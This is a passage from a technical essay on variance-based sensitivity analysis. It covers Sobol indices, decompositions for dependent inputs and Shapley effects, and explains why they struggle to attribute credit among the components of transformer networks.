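Better technique will not remove the conflict between independence and realism, because B is a function of A. A function of A can be independent of A only if it never changes, so any design that makes B vary independently of A must produce pairs of values that no prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove a geometric version. Suppose that the natural values of two activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin. Enough swaps will produce points outside any shape except a box with its sides along the axes, which is the shape that independent activations would fill.

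Does it matter if the activations are off-distribution? Sometimes it matters a great deal. Add one more term to the toy network:

$$Y = A + B + C + (A - B)^2 .$$

On every real prompt $A = B$, so the new term is zero and the network behaves as before. The indices stay the same under natural variation, and also when the experimenter swaps A and lets B recompute. But if the experimenter swaps A and holds B fixed, the output changes by $D - D^2$, where $D = X - X'$ has variance 2. The mean square of this change is $2 + 12 = 14$, which raises A's score from 0.2 to 1.4. The score should be a share of the variance, and Guo and colleagues treat a value above one as a warning sign of unrealistic activations.

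There is no such warning when the random inputs are masks. At $x = z = 1$, the extra term equals 1 when A is on and B is off, and 0 otherwise, so it exactly makes up for B's absence, a simple case of self-repair. The output simplifies to $2m_A + m_C$, and the shares become 0.8 for A, 0 for B and 0.2 for C. These shares look plausible and sum to one, but a pathway that never operates on a real prompt has reduced B's share to 0.

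Li and Janson doubt that "off-distribution" is a useful objection to interventions on internal components, because a neuron's value can usually be worked out almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any intervention is off-distribution. They care instead about whether the replacement affects later layers as a harmless one would. Grant and colleagues similarly hold that a departure from the natural range is harmless if it has no effect on the rest of the network, but dangerous if it activates hidden pathways. They add that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. For example, B's mask score of zero is misleading about how the network computes its answer on real prompts, but it is a correct guide to pruning, at least for this prompt, since deleting B would leave the output at 3.

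## What happens to the variance decomposition when inputs are dependent?

Engineers often cannot make their inputs independent, for instance when safety or cost limits rule out some combinations of design parameters. A researcher who only observes a network on real prompts has the same problem. Engineers have tried several ways to extend the Hoeffding decomposition to dependent inputs, but each either loses a property of the original decomposition or assumes something about the input distribution that may not hold for a network.

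The oldest fix, suggested by Sobol, is to collect dependent inputs into groups that are independent of one another and score only the groups. In the three-component toy network, A and B would get a joint score of 0.8 and C would keep its score of 0.2. However, all the components of a transformer compute their outputs from the same prompt, so they would usually form one group with a score of 1.

### Two correlated inputs

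Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, show what goes wrong with the usual formulas in the simplest possible case. Let $Y = \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2$, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. Subtracting conditional means in the usual way gives

$$G_1 = (\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2)X_1, \qquad G_2 = (\beta_2 + \rho\beta_1)X_2, \qquad G_{12} = -\rho(\beta_2 X_1 + \beta_1 X_2).$$

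These terms still add up to $Y$, but they are no longer orthogonal. When $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, $\mathrm{Var}(Y) = 3$. Then $G_1 = 1.5X_1$ and $G_2 = 1.5X_2$ each have variance 2.25, and $G_{12} = -0.5(X_1 + X_2)$ has variance 0.75. The three variances sum to 5.25, which is more than $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$.

The proof of orthogonality averaged over one input, assuming that its distribution did not depend on the others. Here $X_1$ helps predict $X_2$, so $E[Y \mid X_1]$ includes half of $X_2$ in the effect of $X_1$. $E[Y \mid X_2]$ likewise includes half of $X_1$, and $G_{12}$ then has to subtract what was counted twice, so a function that only adds its inputs acquires an interaction term. Defining the interaction's share by subtracting explained variances gives a negative result, since $3 - 2.25 - 2.25 = -1.5$, or minus half the output variance. *Pick and Freeze estimation of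 sensitivity index for static and dynamic models* (2016) calls the ordinary notion of interaction "meaningless" for dependent inputs.

### Keeping only part of the orthogonality

Stone and Hooker proposed a weaker requirement called hierarchical orthogonality, under which two terms $G_A$ and $G_B$ must be orthogonal only if one of the sets $A$ and $B$ contains the other. The interaction $G_{12}$ must be orthogonal to every function of $X_1$ alone and every function of $X_2$ alone, so it contains nothing that either input could explain by itself. But $G_1$ and $G_2$ may be correlated with each other. For $Y = X_1 + X_2$, the natural split $G_1 = X_1$, $G_2 = X_2$ and $G_{12} = 0$ satisfies this requirement.

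For two inputs, finding the terms means solving a pair of equations in which each term depends on the other:

$$G_1 = E[Y - G_2 \mid X_1] - E[Y], \qquad G_2 = E[Y - G_1 \mid X_2] - E[Y].$$

In *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur solve the equations by alternating between them. In the example, if $G_2$ starts at 0, the first equation gives $G_1 = 1.5X_1$, and the second then gives $G_2 = 0.75X_2$. With this $G_2$, the first equation gives $G_1 = 1.125X_1$, and the next round gives about $1.03X_1$. Each round multiplies the error by $\rho^2$, here one quarter, so the coefficients converge to 1.

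If $\rho = 1$, the two inputs are copies and the error never shrinks. Starting from $G_2 = 0$, the procedure immediately settles on $G_1 = 2X_1$ and $G_2 = 0$. Starting from $G_2 = X_2$, it settles on $G_1 = X_1$ and $G_2 = X_2$. Both answers satisfy the equations. Chastaing and colleagues prove convergence only when $X_1$ is not a function of $X_2$, a condition that fails when one component copies another.

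Their existence and uniqueness theorem needs a stronger condition. Write $p$ for the joint density of the inputs, and $p_A$ and $p_{-A}$ for the densities of the inputs inside and outside a set $A$. There must be a constant $M > 0$ such that, for every $A$,

$$p(x) \ge M\, p_A(x_A)\, p_{-A}(x_{-A}).$$

This condition means that every combination of values must have at least a fixed fraction of the density it would have if the two groups were independent. It rules out combinations that never occur even though their parts do. For example, inputs distributed uniformly over the triangle $x_1 \le x_2$ violate it.

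Owen and Prieur point out that even correlated Gaussian inputs violate this condition, although their density is positive everywhere. With $\rho = 0.5$, the density at $(3, -3)$ is about one seven-thousandth of what it would be under independence, and the ratio tends to zero further out in that direction. Mixtures satisfy the condition if a fixed fraction of the cases come from independent inputs with the same marginal distributions. In a network, this would mean giving components independent activations in some runs.

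### Importances below zero

Since terms such as $G_1$ and $G_2$ may be correlated, the variance of $Y$ now includes covariances. Chastaing and colleagues assign them to the terms involved:

$$S_A = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G_A) + \sum_{B} \mathrm{Cov}(G_A, G_B)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where the sum runs over the non-empty sets $B$ that neither contain $A$ nor lie inside it. These indices sum to one, and with independent inputs they reduce to Sobol indices.

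In a simulation with $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2$ and positively correlated inputs, the average estimates of the paper's indices were 0.42 for $X_1$, 0.41 for $X_2$ and 0.17 for the interaction. The classical formulas gave 0.64, 0.65 and 0.41, a total of 1.7. The paper reports 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22 as the exact values of its indices, but that calculation treats $X_1X_2$ minus its mean as a pure interaction. It isn't one when the inputs are correlated, because a large value of $X_1^2$ makes a large product more likely. Part of the product's variance therefore belongs to the single-input terms, which is consistent with the estimates being higher than the exact values for $X_1$ and $X_2$ and lower for the interaction.

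A negative covariance can outweigh the variance next to it. Let $Y = X_1 + 3X_2$ with correlation $-0.5$, so $\mathrm{Var}(Y) = 1 + 9 - 3 = 7$. Then

$$S_1 = \frac{1 - 1.5}{7} \approx -0.07, \qquad S_2 = \frac{9 - 1.5}{7} \approx 1.07.$$

Owen and Prieur object that an input the function ignores would score zero and so rank above $X_1$, which the function depends on. If the coefficient were 2 instead of 3, the index of $X_1$ would also be zero, so it would not distinguish $X_1$ from an ignored input.

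*Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* addresses this by reporting the two parts of the index separately. In the example, $X_1$ has a variance part of $1/7$ and a covariance part of $-1.5/7$. When the covariance part is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance part, the paper suggests that the input "may not be so significant". This would be a poor guide for a component that partly cancels what another component writes. Removing $X_1$ would raise the output variance from 7 to 9, so $X_1$ considerably damps the output. A negative index at least records the direction of this effect, which ranking by absolute size would lose. The paper calls the effect of the split on the conclusions an open problem.

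### When one input restricts another

Holes also cause trouble for Sobol's pick-freeze method, the sampling method that engineers use most. Like a swap, it keeps some inputs at their current values (freeze) and draws new values for the others (pick). Owen and Prieur test the method on the simplest distribution with a hole, in which $(X_1, X_2)$ takes only the values $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. If the experimenter freezes $X_1$ at 1, $X_2$ has to be 0, so there is no other value to pick.

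If we ignore the restriction and draw the new value from the input's overall distribution, two models that agree on every possible input can get different scores. Suppose the three points are equally likely and $Y = X_1 + X_2$, which has variance $2/9$. Redrawing $X_1$ this way changes the output by a mean square of $4/9$, so the redraw formula gives a total index of 1. But one redraw in nine produces $(1,1)$, which never occurs in the input distribution. Now let $Y$ be 1 if either input is 1, and 0 otherwise. This function differs from $X_1 + X_2$ only at $(1,1)$, where it gives 1 instead of 2, but its total index for $X_1$ is $3/4$.

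The alternative is to draw $X_1$ from its distribution given the frozen value of $X_2$. This avoids the impossible point, and $X_1$ gets a total index of $3/4$ for both functions. However, its first-order index is only $1/4$. With independent inputs, a gap between the two indices would indicate an interaction. But $X_1 + X_2$ has no interaction, and the gap here comes from the negative correlation between the inputs.

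### Transforming the inputs

Another approach replaces the dependent inputs with independent ones and decomposes the variance in terms of those. Mara and Tarantola do this in *Variance-based sensitivity indices for models with dependent inputs* by orthogonalising the inputs, which separates an input's own contribution from its joint contribution with others.

The most general version is the Rosenblatt transform. It replaces the first input with its percentile, $U_1 = F_1(X_1)$, where $F_1$ is the cumulative distribution function of $X_1$. It replaces the second with its percentile among cases that have the same value of the first, $U_2 = F_2(X_2 \mid X_1)$, and each later input with its percentile given all the inputs before it. For continuous inputs with a joint density, the new variables are independent and contain the same information as the old ones, so the classical decomposition applies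 to them.

For two correlated Gaussian inputs, the same idea amounts to writing $X_2 = \rho X_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is independent of $X_1$. Then

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 = (1+\rho)X_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z.$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, the first variable accounts for $2.25/3 = 0.75$ of the variance and the second for 0.25. Starting with $X_2$ instead reverses the scores, even though the function and the distribution are symmetric in the two inputs. With $d$ inputs there are $d!$ possible orders, about $6 \times 10^{23}$ for the 24 blocks of GPT-2 small. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) concludes that when the scores depend strongly on the order, it is unclear which order to trust.

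Mara, Tarantola and Annoni, in *Non-parametric methods for global sensitivity analysis of model output with dependent inputs*, define different indices for an input depending on its place in the order. Their method, as Iooss and Prieur describe it, uses only $d$ of the orders, chosen so that every input comes first once and last once. The order in which an input comes first gives its "full" indices, which include whatever it shares with the other inputs, and the order in which it comes last gives its "independent" indices, which leave that out. The full first-order index and the independent total index are the classical $S_i$ and $S_{T_i}$.

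The additional indices help answer the engineers' question about which inputs to fix. An input's independent total index can be zero merely because another input carries the same information. Component A of the toy network, for example, has an independent total index of 0 but a full total index of 0.8, so a researcher who checked both would not mistake it for a useless component. Iooss and Prieur explain that if both indices are zero for an input, the output can be written without it.

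The transform doesn't work for exact copies, though. If B always equals A, B has only one possible value given A, so its percentile carries no information. Whichever of the two comes first is credited with their whole joint effect. The problem is worse in a transformer, where an early component may output a vector that identifies the entire prompt. If that component comes first, it determines every later activation, and the others explain no additional variance. The order of computation is one natural order to use, but the variance decomposition doesn't imply it, so using it is a choice about what the score should mean.

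### Projecting at an angle

*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) presents a decomposition that treats all inputs alike and does not require Chastaing and colleagues' condition on the density. The paper represents random variables as vectors whose squared length is their mean square, so the cosine of the angle between two centred variables is their correlation. The functions of the inputs that have finite variance then form a vector space, and decomposing $Y$ means finding its coordinates in that space.

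The construction starts with the smallest sets of inputs. $V_\emptyset$ contains the constants, and $V_1$ contains the functions of $X_1$ that are orthogonal to the constants, which means that they average to zero. $V_2$ is the same for $X_2$. $V_{12}$ contains the functions of both inputs that are orthogonal to everything in $V_\emptyset$, $V_1$ and $V_2$. Larger sets follow the same pattern. Hierarchical orthogonality follows from this construction, but $V_1$ and $V_2$ are orthogonal to each other only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent.

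When axes are not at right angles, a vector can be projected onto one of them orthogonally, by dropping a perpendicular, or obliquely, by moving parallel to the other axes. In the Gaussian example with $\rho = 0.5$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are vectors at an angle of 60 degrees, and $Y$ is their sum. The orthogonal projection of $Y$ onto the first axis is $1.5X_1$, which is the conditional mean $E[Y \mid X_1]$. The oblique projection is $X_1$. The classical formula uses conditional means, which are orthogonal projections, so it double-counts when the axes are not at right angles, whereas oblique projections give terms that add up to $Y$. Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that the two projections agree for every function only if the inputs are independent.

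They then split each term's contribution to the variance into a structural part, $\mathrm{Var}(G_A)$, and a correlative part, the sum of its covariances with the other terms. Chastaing and colleagues had already used this split, so the total for an input can still be negative. A new index measures the effect of dependence by the mean squared difference between the oblique and orthogonal projections. In the example, this is the variance of $X_1 - 1.5X_1$, or 0.25. All such differences are zero if and only if the inputs are independent.

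They also propose an index of pure interaction, which requires running the model on mutually independent inputs that keep their individual distributions. For network components, Guo and colleagues' swap scores approximate this index, and computing the index itself may require off-distribution activations.

### The two assumptions

Il Idrissi and colleagues need two assumptions for the coordinates to be unique. They call these "non-perfect functional dependence" and "non-degenerate stochastic dependence". The second prevents the axes from getting too close to one another.

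To state it, take two sets of inputs $A$ and $B$. Consider the functions of $X_A$ and the functions of $X_B$, and remove from both whatever functions they have in common. The maximal partial correlation $c(A,B)$ is the highest correlation that any remaining pair of functions can reach. Now build a matrix with one row and one column for every set of inputs, with 1 on the diagonal and $-c(A,B)$ elsewhere. The assumption is that this matrix, which they name after the mathematician Ivan Feshchenko, is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. Writing $\lambda$ for the smallest eigenvalue, they can then show that

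$$E\Big[\Big(\sum_A G_A\Big)^2\Big] \ge \lambda \sum_A E[G_A^2].$$

It follows that the decomposition is unique. If $Y$ had two decompositions, the differences between their terms would sum to zero. The left side would then be zero, so every difference on the right would have to be zero.

Two correlated Gaussian inputs satisfy this assumption for any $\rho$ strictly between $-1$ and $1$, because their maximal correlation is $|\rho|$ and the smallest eigenvalue is $1 - |\rho|$. The assumption improves on the condition that Chastaing and colleagues required.

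But the assumption is harder to satisfy with more inputs. Suppose that each pair of $d$ inputs has the same maximal correlation $c$. The part of the matrix for single inputs has an eigenvalue of $1 - (d-1)c$, which must be positive, so $c$ must be below $1/(d-1)$. This limit is 0.5 for three inputs and about 0.04 for 24. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a unique decomposition may exist beyond these limits, but the theorem would not guarantee one for 24 network blocks with even modest correlations, let alone for thousands of neurons. The abstract calls the conditions "very mild", which seems fair for a few engineering inputs but not for a network.

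### Why a network violates the other assumption

Non-perfect functional dependence, a more basic requirement, means that any quantity that can be computed from $X_A$ alone and also from $X_B$ alone must depend only on the inputs that $A$ and $B$ share. So no input can be a function of the others unless it is constant.

If component $j$ computes its output from the outputs of an earlier set of components $A$, then $X_j = T(X_A)$ for some function $T$, so $X_j$ can be computed either from $X_A$ or from $X_j$ itself. Because $A$ and $\{j\}$ are disjoint, the assumption implies that anything computable from both $X_A$ and $X_j$ is constant, so $X_j$ must be constant. The assumption therefore fails if component $j$ gives different outputs on different prompts, as any component worth scoring does.

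In a transformer, each block's input is the sum of the embedding and all earlier blocks' outputs. If the list of inputs includes the embedding, the proof therefore applies to every block whose output varies. Leaving the embedding out doesn't help much in practice, because two prompts in a finite sample rarely give exactly the same activation vector. A block's output therefore usually identifies the prompt, and the prompt determines the output of every other block. Individual neurons are less informative, since many output exactly zero on a large share of prompts, but they are still functions of what came before them.

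One could make the dependence imperfect by adding a little random noise to a component's output. Suppose a network computes $Y = A + B$, where B is a copy of A plus independent noise. The decomposition is now unique, with $G_A = A$ and $G_B = B$. If the last step computed $2A$ instead, the decomposition would be $G_A = 2A$ and $G_B = 0$. The two networks would be indistinguishable if B copied A exactly, so the only evidence that separates them comes from cases where the noise makes B differ from A.

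The score therefore depends on how the network handles states it does not normally reach. It is also fragile when the noise is small. If the noise's standard deviation is one hundredth of A's, an output error the size of the noise can change B's coefficient from 1 to 0. Larger noise makes the estimate more stable but takes the network further off-distribution.

### Categorical inputs and identical components

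A more recent result allows inputs to be functions of one another, provided that each takes only a finite number of values. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, give explicit building blocks for the decomposition. For inputs that are 0 or 1, there is one for each set $A$:

$$\phi_A(x) = \frac{(-1)^{\text{number of ones in } x_A}}{p_A(x_A)},$$

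where $p_A(x_A)$ is the probability of the values in $A$ and $\phi_\emptyset = 1$. Dividing by this probability takes care of the dependence. When we average $\phi_A$ over one of its inputs with the others in $A$ fixed, the probabilities cancel and leave a $+1$ and a $-1$, which sum to zero. This gives hierarchical orthogonality without assuming independence. The coefficients that combine the building blocks into $Y$ are the solution of a system of linear equations.

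Ferrere and colleagues prove that these functions can represent any output, whatever the dependence between the inputs. The representation is unique only if every combination of input values can occur. With $d$ binary inputs there are $2^d$ of these functions, but if only $r$ combinations can occur, the output is specified by $r$ numbers, one for each combination. When $r$ is smaller than $2^d$, some of the functions are redundant.

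Only three of the four building blocks are needed for the three-point distribution. The constant and the two single-input functions are kept, and the interaction is left out for simplicity. Another reason to leave it out is that the interaction function is not orthogonal to functions of $X_1$. Given $X_1 = 1$, only one value of $X_2$ is possible, so the $+1$ and $-1$ no longer cancel.

For two identical binary components, even a preference for simple terms does not settle the matter. Let $X_1 = X_2$ be a fair coin and let $Y = X_1 + X_2$, which has variance 1. Only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ occur. For any number $t$, set

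$$G_1 = 2t\left(X_1 - \tfrac12\right), \qquad G_2 = 2(1-t)\left(X_2 - \tfrac12\right), \qquad G_{12} = 0.$$

Together with the constant 1, these terms add up to $Y$ on both possible inputs. They average to zero, so they satisfy hierarchical orthogonality. With the covariance included, the importance of the first component is $t^2 + t(1-t) = t$, and that of the second is $1 - t$. Splits of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and even $-1$ and 2 all fit the data perfectly. Ferrere and colleagues call choosing a basis in this case an arbitrary "attribution choice".

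Their algorithm chooses by going through the building blocks in a fixed order, simplest first, and keeping each one that adds something new. In one test, the output was the sign of $X_1 - X_2 + 0.5X_3$, where $X_3$ was always equal to $X_2$ and the independent inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ were uniform on $\{0, 1, 2\}$. $X_1$ accounted for 7/9 of the variance, $X_2$ for 1/9 and their interaction for the remaining 1/9. $X_3$ scored zero, although it appears in the formula. If the algorithm had considered $X_3$ before $X_2$, their scores would have been swapped.

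Data from neural networks usually lack some combinations of component states. Suppose a researcher labels each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as active or inactive on each prompt. A million prompts can show at most a million of the about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible patterns. A preference for simple terms may still produce a compact description. On a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms with 22 categorical features, Ferrere and colleagues reproduced a classifier's output almost exactly from single-feature terms alone, but for a transformer that classified poker hands, such terms explained only 0.3% of the variance. Even when simple terms suffice, a good fit cannot determine how to divide the credit between identical components.

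The paper describes this non-uniqueness as "a geometric property of the data support" and argues that it affects any additive decomposition of such data. To fix $t$, a researcher needs either an intervention that makes the components differ or a convention such as the Shapley effect's equal split, $t = 0.5$.

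## Do Shapley effects solve the problem of dependence?

The Shapley effect is the best-known convention for dividing credit between inputs that carry the same information. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Shapley effects exist for any inputs, however dependent, as long as the output has a finite variance, and they are never negative. The decompositions for dependent inputs, by contrast, need conditions on the input distribution and can give an important input a negative score. But Shapley effects measure how much knowing an input helps predict the output, which in a network can differ greatly from what a component does.

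### The Shapley value

A cooperative game has $d$ players and a value function, which assigns to every set $A$ of players the amount $\mathrm{val}(A)$ that they can earn without the others. The empty set earns nothing. A rule for dividing the full team's earnings gives each player $i$ a share $\phi_i$. Owen and Prieur list four properties that such a rule should have:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full team.
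- Symmetry: if adding player $i$ to a set always has the same effect as adding player $j$, their shares are equal.
- Dummy: if adding player $i$ never changes the value of any set, its share is zero.
- Additivity: if the value function is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of its shares under those two.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule has all four properties:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{A \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|A|}^{-1} \bigl[\mathrm{val}(A \cup \{i\}) - \mathrm{val}(A)\bigr].$$

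The formula is an average over the orders in which the players can join the team. Suppose they join one at a time, with every order equally likely, and each receives the amount by which the value rises when it joins. A player's Shapley value is the average amount it receives. The binomial coefficient accounts for the number of orders in which exactly the members of $A$ come before player $i$.

For the Shapley effect, the players are the inputs and the value of a set is its closed index. An input's Shapley effect is the average increase in explained variance when that input becomes known, if the inputs are revealed one at a time in a random order. Owen introduced Shapley effects for independent inputs in 2014, and Song, Nelson and Staum argued for using them with dependent inputs two years later.

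The toy network, where B copies A and $Y = A + B + C = 2X + Z$, has only six orders.

| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In each ordering, whichever of A and B comes first reveals $X$ and receives 0.8, and the other receives 0. Averaging over the orderings gives each 0.4, which is the equal split ($t = 0.5$ in the earlier example with two identical components).

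### Why the effects are never negative and sum to one

Learning one more input cannot reduce the share of variance that the known inputs explain. By the law of total variance,

$$\mathrm{val}(A \cup \{i\}) - \mathrm{val}(A) = \frac{E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[Y \mid X_{A \cup \{i\}}] \,\big|\, X_A\bigr)\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \ge 0,$$

so every gain in every order is at least zero, and so is the average. The gains in any one order start from a value of 0 and end at 1, so they sum to one, and therefore the averages do too. Neither argument requires independence.

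For $Y = X_1 + 3X_2$ with correlation $-0.5$, the covariance-based index of $X_1$ was $-0.07$. Its Shapley effect is $+0.07$, and that of $X_2$ is 0.93. Shapley effects are never negative, so an input that the function depends on can no longer rank below one that it ignores because of a negative score. However, the Shapley effect doesn't show that $X_1$ damps the output, as the negative index did.

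Shapley effects are the same whether the value of a set is its closed index or its total index. The total index of a set is one minus the closed index of the remaining inputs. Adding input $i$ to a set therefore raises the total index by as much as removing $i$ from the remaining inputs lowers their closed index. This is the gain in closed index that $i$ would bring if the inputs were added in reverse order. Every order has exactly one reverse, so the averages over all orders are equal. For component A of the toy network, a researcher who uses Sobol indices has to choose between a first-order index of 0.8 and a total index of 0, whereas the Shapley effect is 0.4 whether it is computed from closed or total indices.

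With independent inputs, the Shapley effect divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved, so $\phi_i$ is the sum of $S_A/|A|$ over all sets $A$ that contain $i$. In the example $Y = X_1 + X_2X_3$, the effects are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Unlike the first-order or total indices, they add up to one, but the 1/4 for $X_2$ doesn't show that $X_2$ matters only in combination with $X_3$. Iooss and Prieur therefore consider Shapley effects imprecise for deciding which input to measure more accurately first.

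### Correlated Gaussian inputs

With only two inputs, each input comes first in one order and last in the other. Its gain when it comes first is its first-order index, and its gain when it comes last is its total index, so

$$\phi_i = \tfrac12\,(S_i + S_{T_i}).$$

For $Y = X_1 + X_2$ with standard normal inputs and correlation $\rho$, the first-order index of each input is $(1+\rho)/2$ and the total index is $(1-\rho)/2$. The Shapley effect of each input is 1/2 at every correlation.

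Iooss and Prieur also consider a case where $X_2$ has twice the standard deviation of $X_1$. The Shapley effect of $X_1$ is then 0.2 without correlation, 0.34 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.5 at $\rho = 1$. As the correlation increases, the effect of $X_2$ falls until the two inputs have equal scores. The Shapley effect lies between the other two indices, whichever of those is larger, and they call this the "sandwich effect". With two inputs, this is true for any model and any distribution, because the Shapley effect is the midpoint of the other two indices.

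With three inputs it can fail. Iooss and Prieur return to $Y = X_1 + X_2X_3$ and let $X_1$ and $X_3$ have correlation $\rho$. In units of variance one for each input, the results for $X_3$ are

$$S_3 = \frac{\rho^2}{2}, \qquad S_{T_3} = \frac{1-\rho^2}{2}, \qquad \phi_3 = \frac14 + \frac{\rho^2}{12}.$$

At $\rho^2 = 0.5$, the first-order and total indices are both 0.25, but the Shapley effect is 0.29. The difference comes from the order $X_2, X_3, X_1$, in which learning $X_3$ gives the product $X_2X_3$ and also helps predict $X_1$, for a gain of 0.75. When $X_3$ comes first, it cannot help with the product, and when it comes last, $X_1$ is already known. The Shapley effect exceeds both indices for correlations between about 0.65 and 0.77 in absolute value, so the two indices, though easier to compute, do not in general bound it.

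### Credit for an input that the model ignores

Let $Y = X_1$, and let $X_2$ be an input that the model never uses but that has correlation $\rho$ with $X_1$. Knowing $X_2$ first explains a share $\rho^2$ of the variance, while learning it after $X_1$ explains nothing more. The Shapley effects are therefore

$$\phi_1 = 1 - \frac{\rho^2}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{\rho^2}{2}.$$

At $\rho = 0.9$, the ignored input receives 40% of the credit. Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, call this problem both "Shapley's joke" and correlation distortion.

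The dummy axiom doesn't prevent an input that the model ignores from getting credit, because the axiom applies to the value function, not the model. A player is a dummy only if it adds no value to any set, including the empty one, and $X_2$ alone does help predict $Y$. According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), a feature gets zero only if it is independent of both the target and all the other features. This condition is slightly too strong, since two ignored inputs that are correlated only with each other would both get zero. But few network components are likely to be independent enough to get zero, because they all process the same prompt.

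For example, an attention head might write the subject of a sentence to the residual stream in a form that no later component reads. The head's output could still predict the answer well and score highly. Likewise, B in the toy network would still score 0.4 if the last step computed $2A + C$, without using B.

### Equal credit for inputs that determine each other

The other awkward result concerns inputs that determine each other exactly. Owen and Prieur use the function

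$$f(x_1, x_2) = 10^6 x_1 + x_2, \qquad \text{where } x_1 = 10^6 x_2 .$$

The function is a million times more sensitive to $x_1$ than to the other input, and $x_1$ has a million times the spread, but both inputs have a Shapley effect of one half. If each of two inputs can be computed from the other, adding either one to a set provides the same information and so explains the same variance. The symmetry axiom then requires equal shares.

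For the same reason, no invertible transformation of an input changes its Shapley effect. Engineers can therefore measure a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit and get the same score. In a network, however, the score does not depend on how strongly a component writes to the output. If B in the toy network output $A/1000$ instead of $A$, its contribution to $Y$ would be a thousandth of A's, but A and B would each have a Shapley effect of 0.25, and C would have 0.50.

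The scores can differ when A determines B but B does not determine A. If B recorded only the sign of A, knowing A would explain at least as much of the output variance as knowing B, whichever other components were also known, so A's effect would be at least as large. But the ordering depends on how much information each component carries rather than on which is computed first, so a later component that combines information from several earlier ones can outrank all of them.

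### How the division into components changes the scores

Shapley effects depend on whether an interpretability researcher scores neurons, heads or whole blocks. Engineers usually don't have to make this choice because their list of inputs is fixed.

Suppose the toy network contained another copy of A that nothing reads. The output would still be $2X + Z$, but three components would now share the 0.8 for revealing $X$, so each would get 0.267. With four copies in total, each would get 0.2, the same as C. With five, A's score would have fallen from twice C's to less than C's, even though the computation of $Y$ had not changed.

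Including the final sum also changes the result. Let the players be A, C and $R = Y$, where R might be the residual stream just before the unembedding. R explains everything by itself, as do A and C together. R gains 1 when it comes first, 0.2 when it comes second after A, 0.8 when it comes second after C, and 0 when it comes last. Averaging over the six orders gives

$$\phi_R = \tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac16 \cdot 0.2 + \tfrac16 \cdot 0.8 = 0.5, \qquad \phi_A = 0.4, \qquad \phi_C = 0.1 .$$

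R has the highest score, although it only collects what A and C have produced.

The additivity axiom makes such results easy to calculate, because the value function here is the sum of two parts. The first part assigns 0.8 to any set that contains at least one carrier of $X$, including R, which accounts for the whole output. The second assigns 0.2 to any set that contains C or R. The Shapley value divides each amount equally among its carriers. If B is added to the list, the 0.8 has three carriers, so A and B get 0.267 each, R gets 0.267 + 0.1 = 0.367, and C gets 0.1.

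Now suppose the researcher scores A and B together as one block. The block gets 0.4 and R gets 0.5, whereas A and B scored separately get a total of 0.533 and R gets only 0.367. A block's score need not equal the sum of its parts' scores, even though all the scores sum to one under both divisions. A researcher who compares an undivided attention block with an MLP block divided into thousands of neurons may therefore give the MLP more credit just because it has more players.

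A related problem has appeared in practice with SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values to explain individual predictions from their input features. SHAP attributions can change a lot while a model's predictions barely change. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) found in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that routine choices, such as binning a continuous feature, can substantially change the feature's importance while the classifier stays the same. In a later comparison, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), binning changed the predicted class in only 0.8–5.8% of cases but materially changed the SHAP attributions in a large majority. These experiments are only indirect evidence about networks, because they concern features of tabular data and binning also alters the values that the classifier receives.

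No score can stay the same when a component is copied, treat identical components equally, and always sum to one. If A kept its 0.8 when a copy appeared, symmetry would require 0.8 for the copy too, and the total would exceed one. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) allows this. It scores a feature by the largest gain from adding it to any set of other features, and duplicating the feature does not change this maximum. In the toy network the scores are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, which sum to 1.8 and match the first-order indices under natural variation.

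### When an activation identifies the whole prompt

Every component could be a carrier. If a component's activation differs for every prompt, an observer who sees it can in principle work out the prompt, run the network and obtain the exact output, so the component's closed index is 1. If this holds for all $K$ components, the first to become known adds 1 and the others add nothing, so every component scores $1/K$. Each of GPT-2 small's 24 blocks would score 4.2%, regardless of the task or how much the block contributed.

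*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the last token's hidden state, the vector in the residual stream after a given layer, almost surely identifies the prompt. The theorem covers left-to-right transformers built from smooth functions, with random initial parameters and any finite number of gradient-descent steps.

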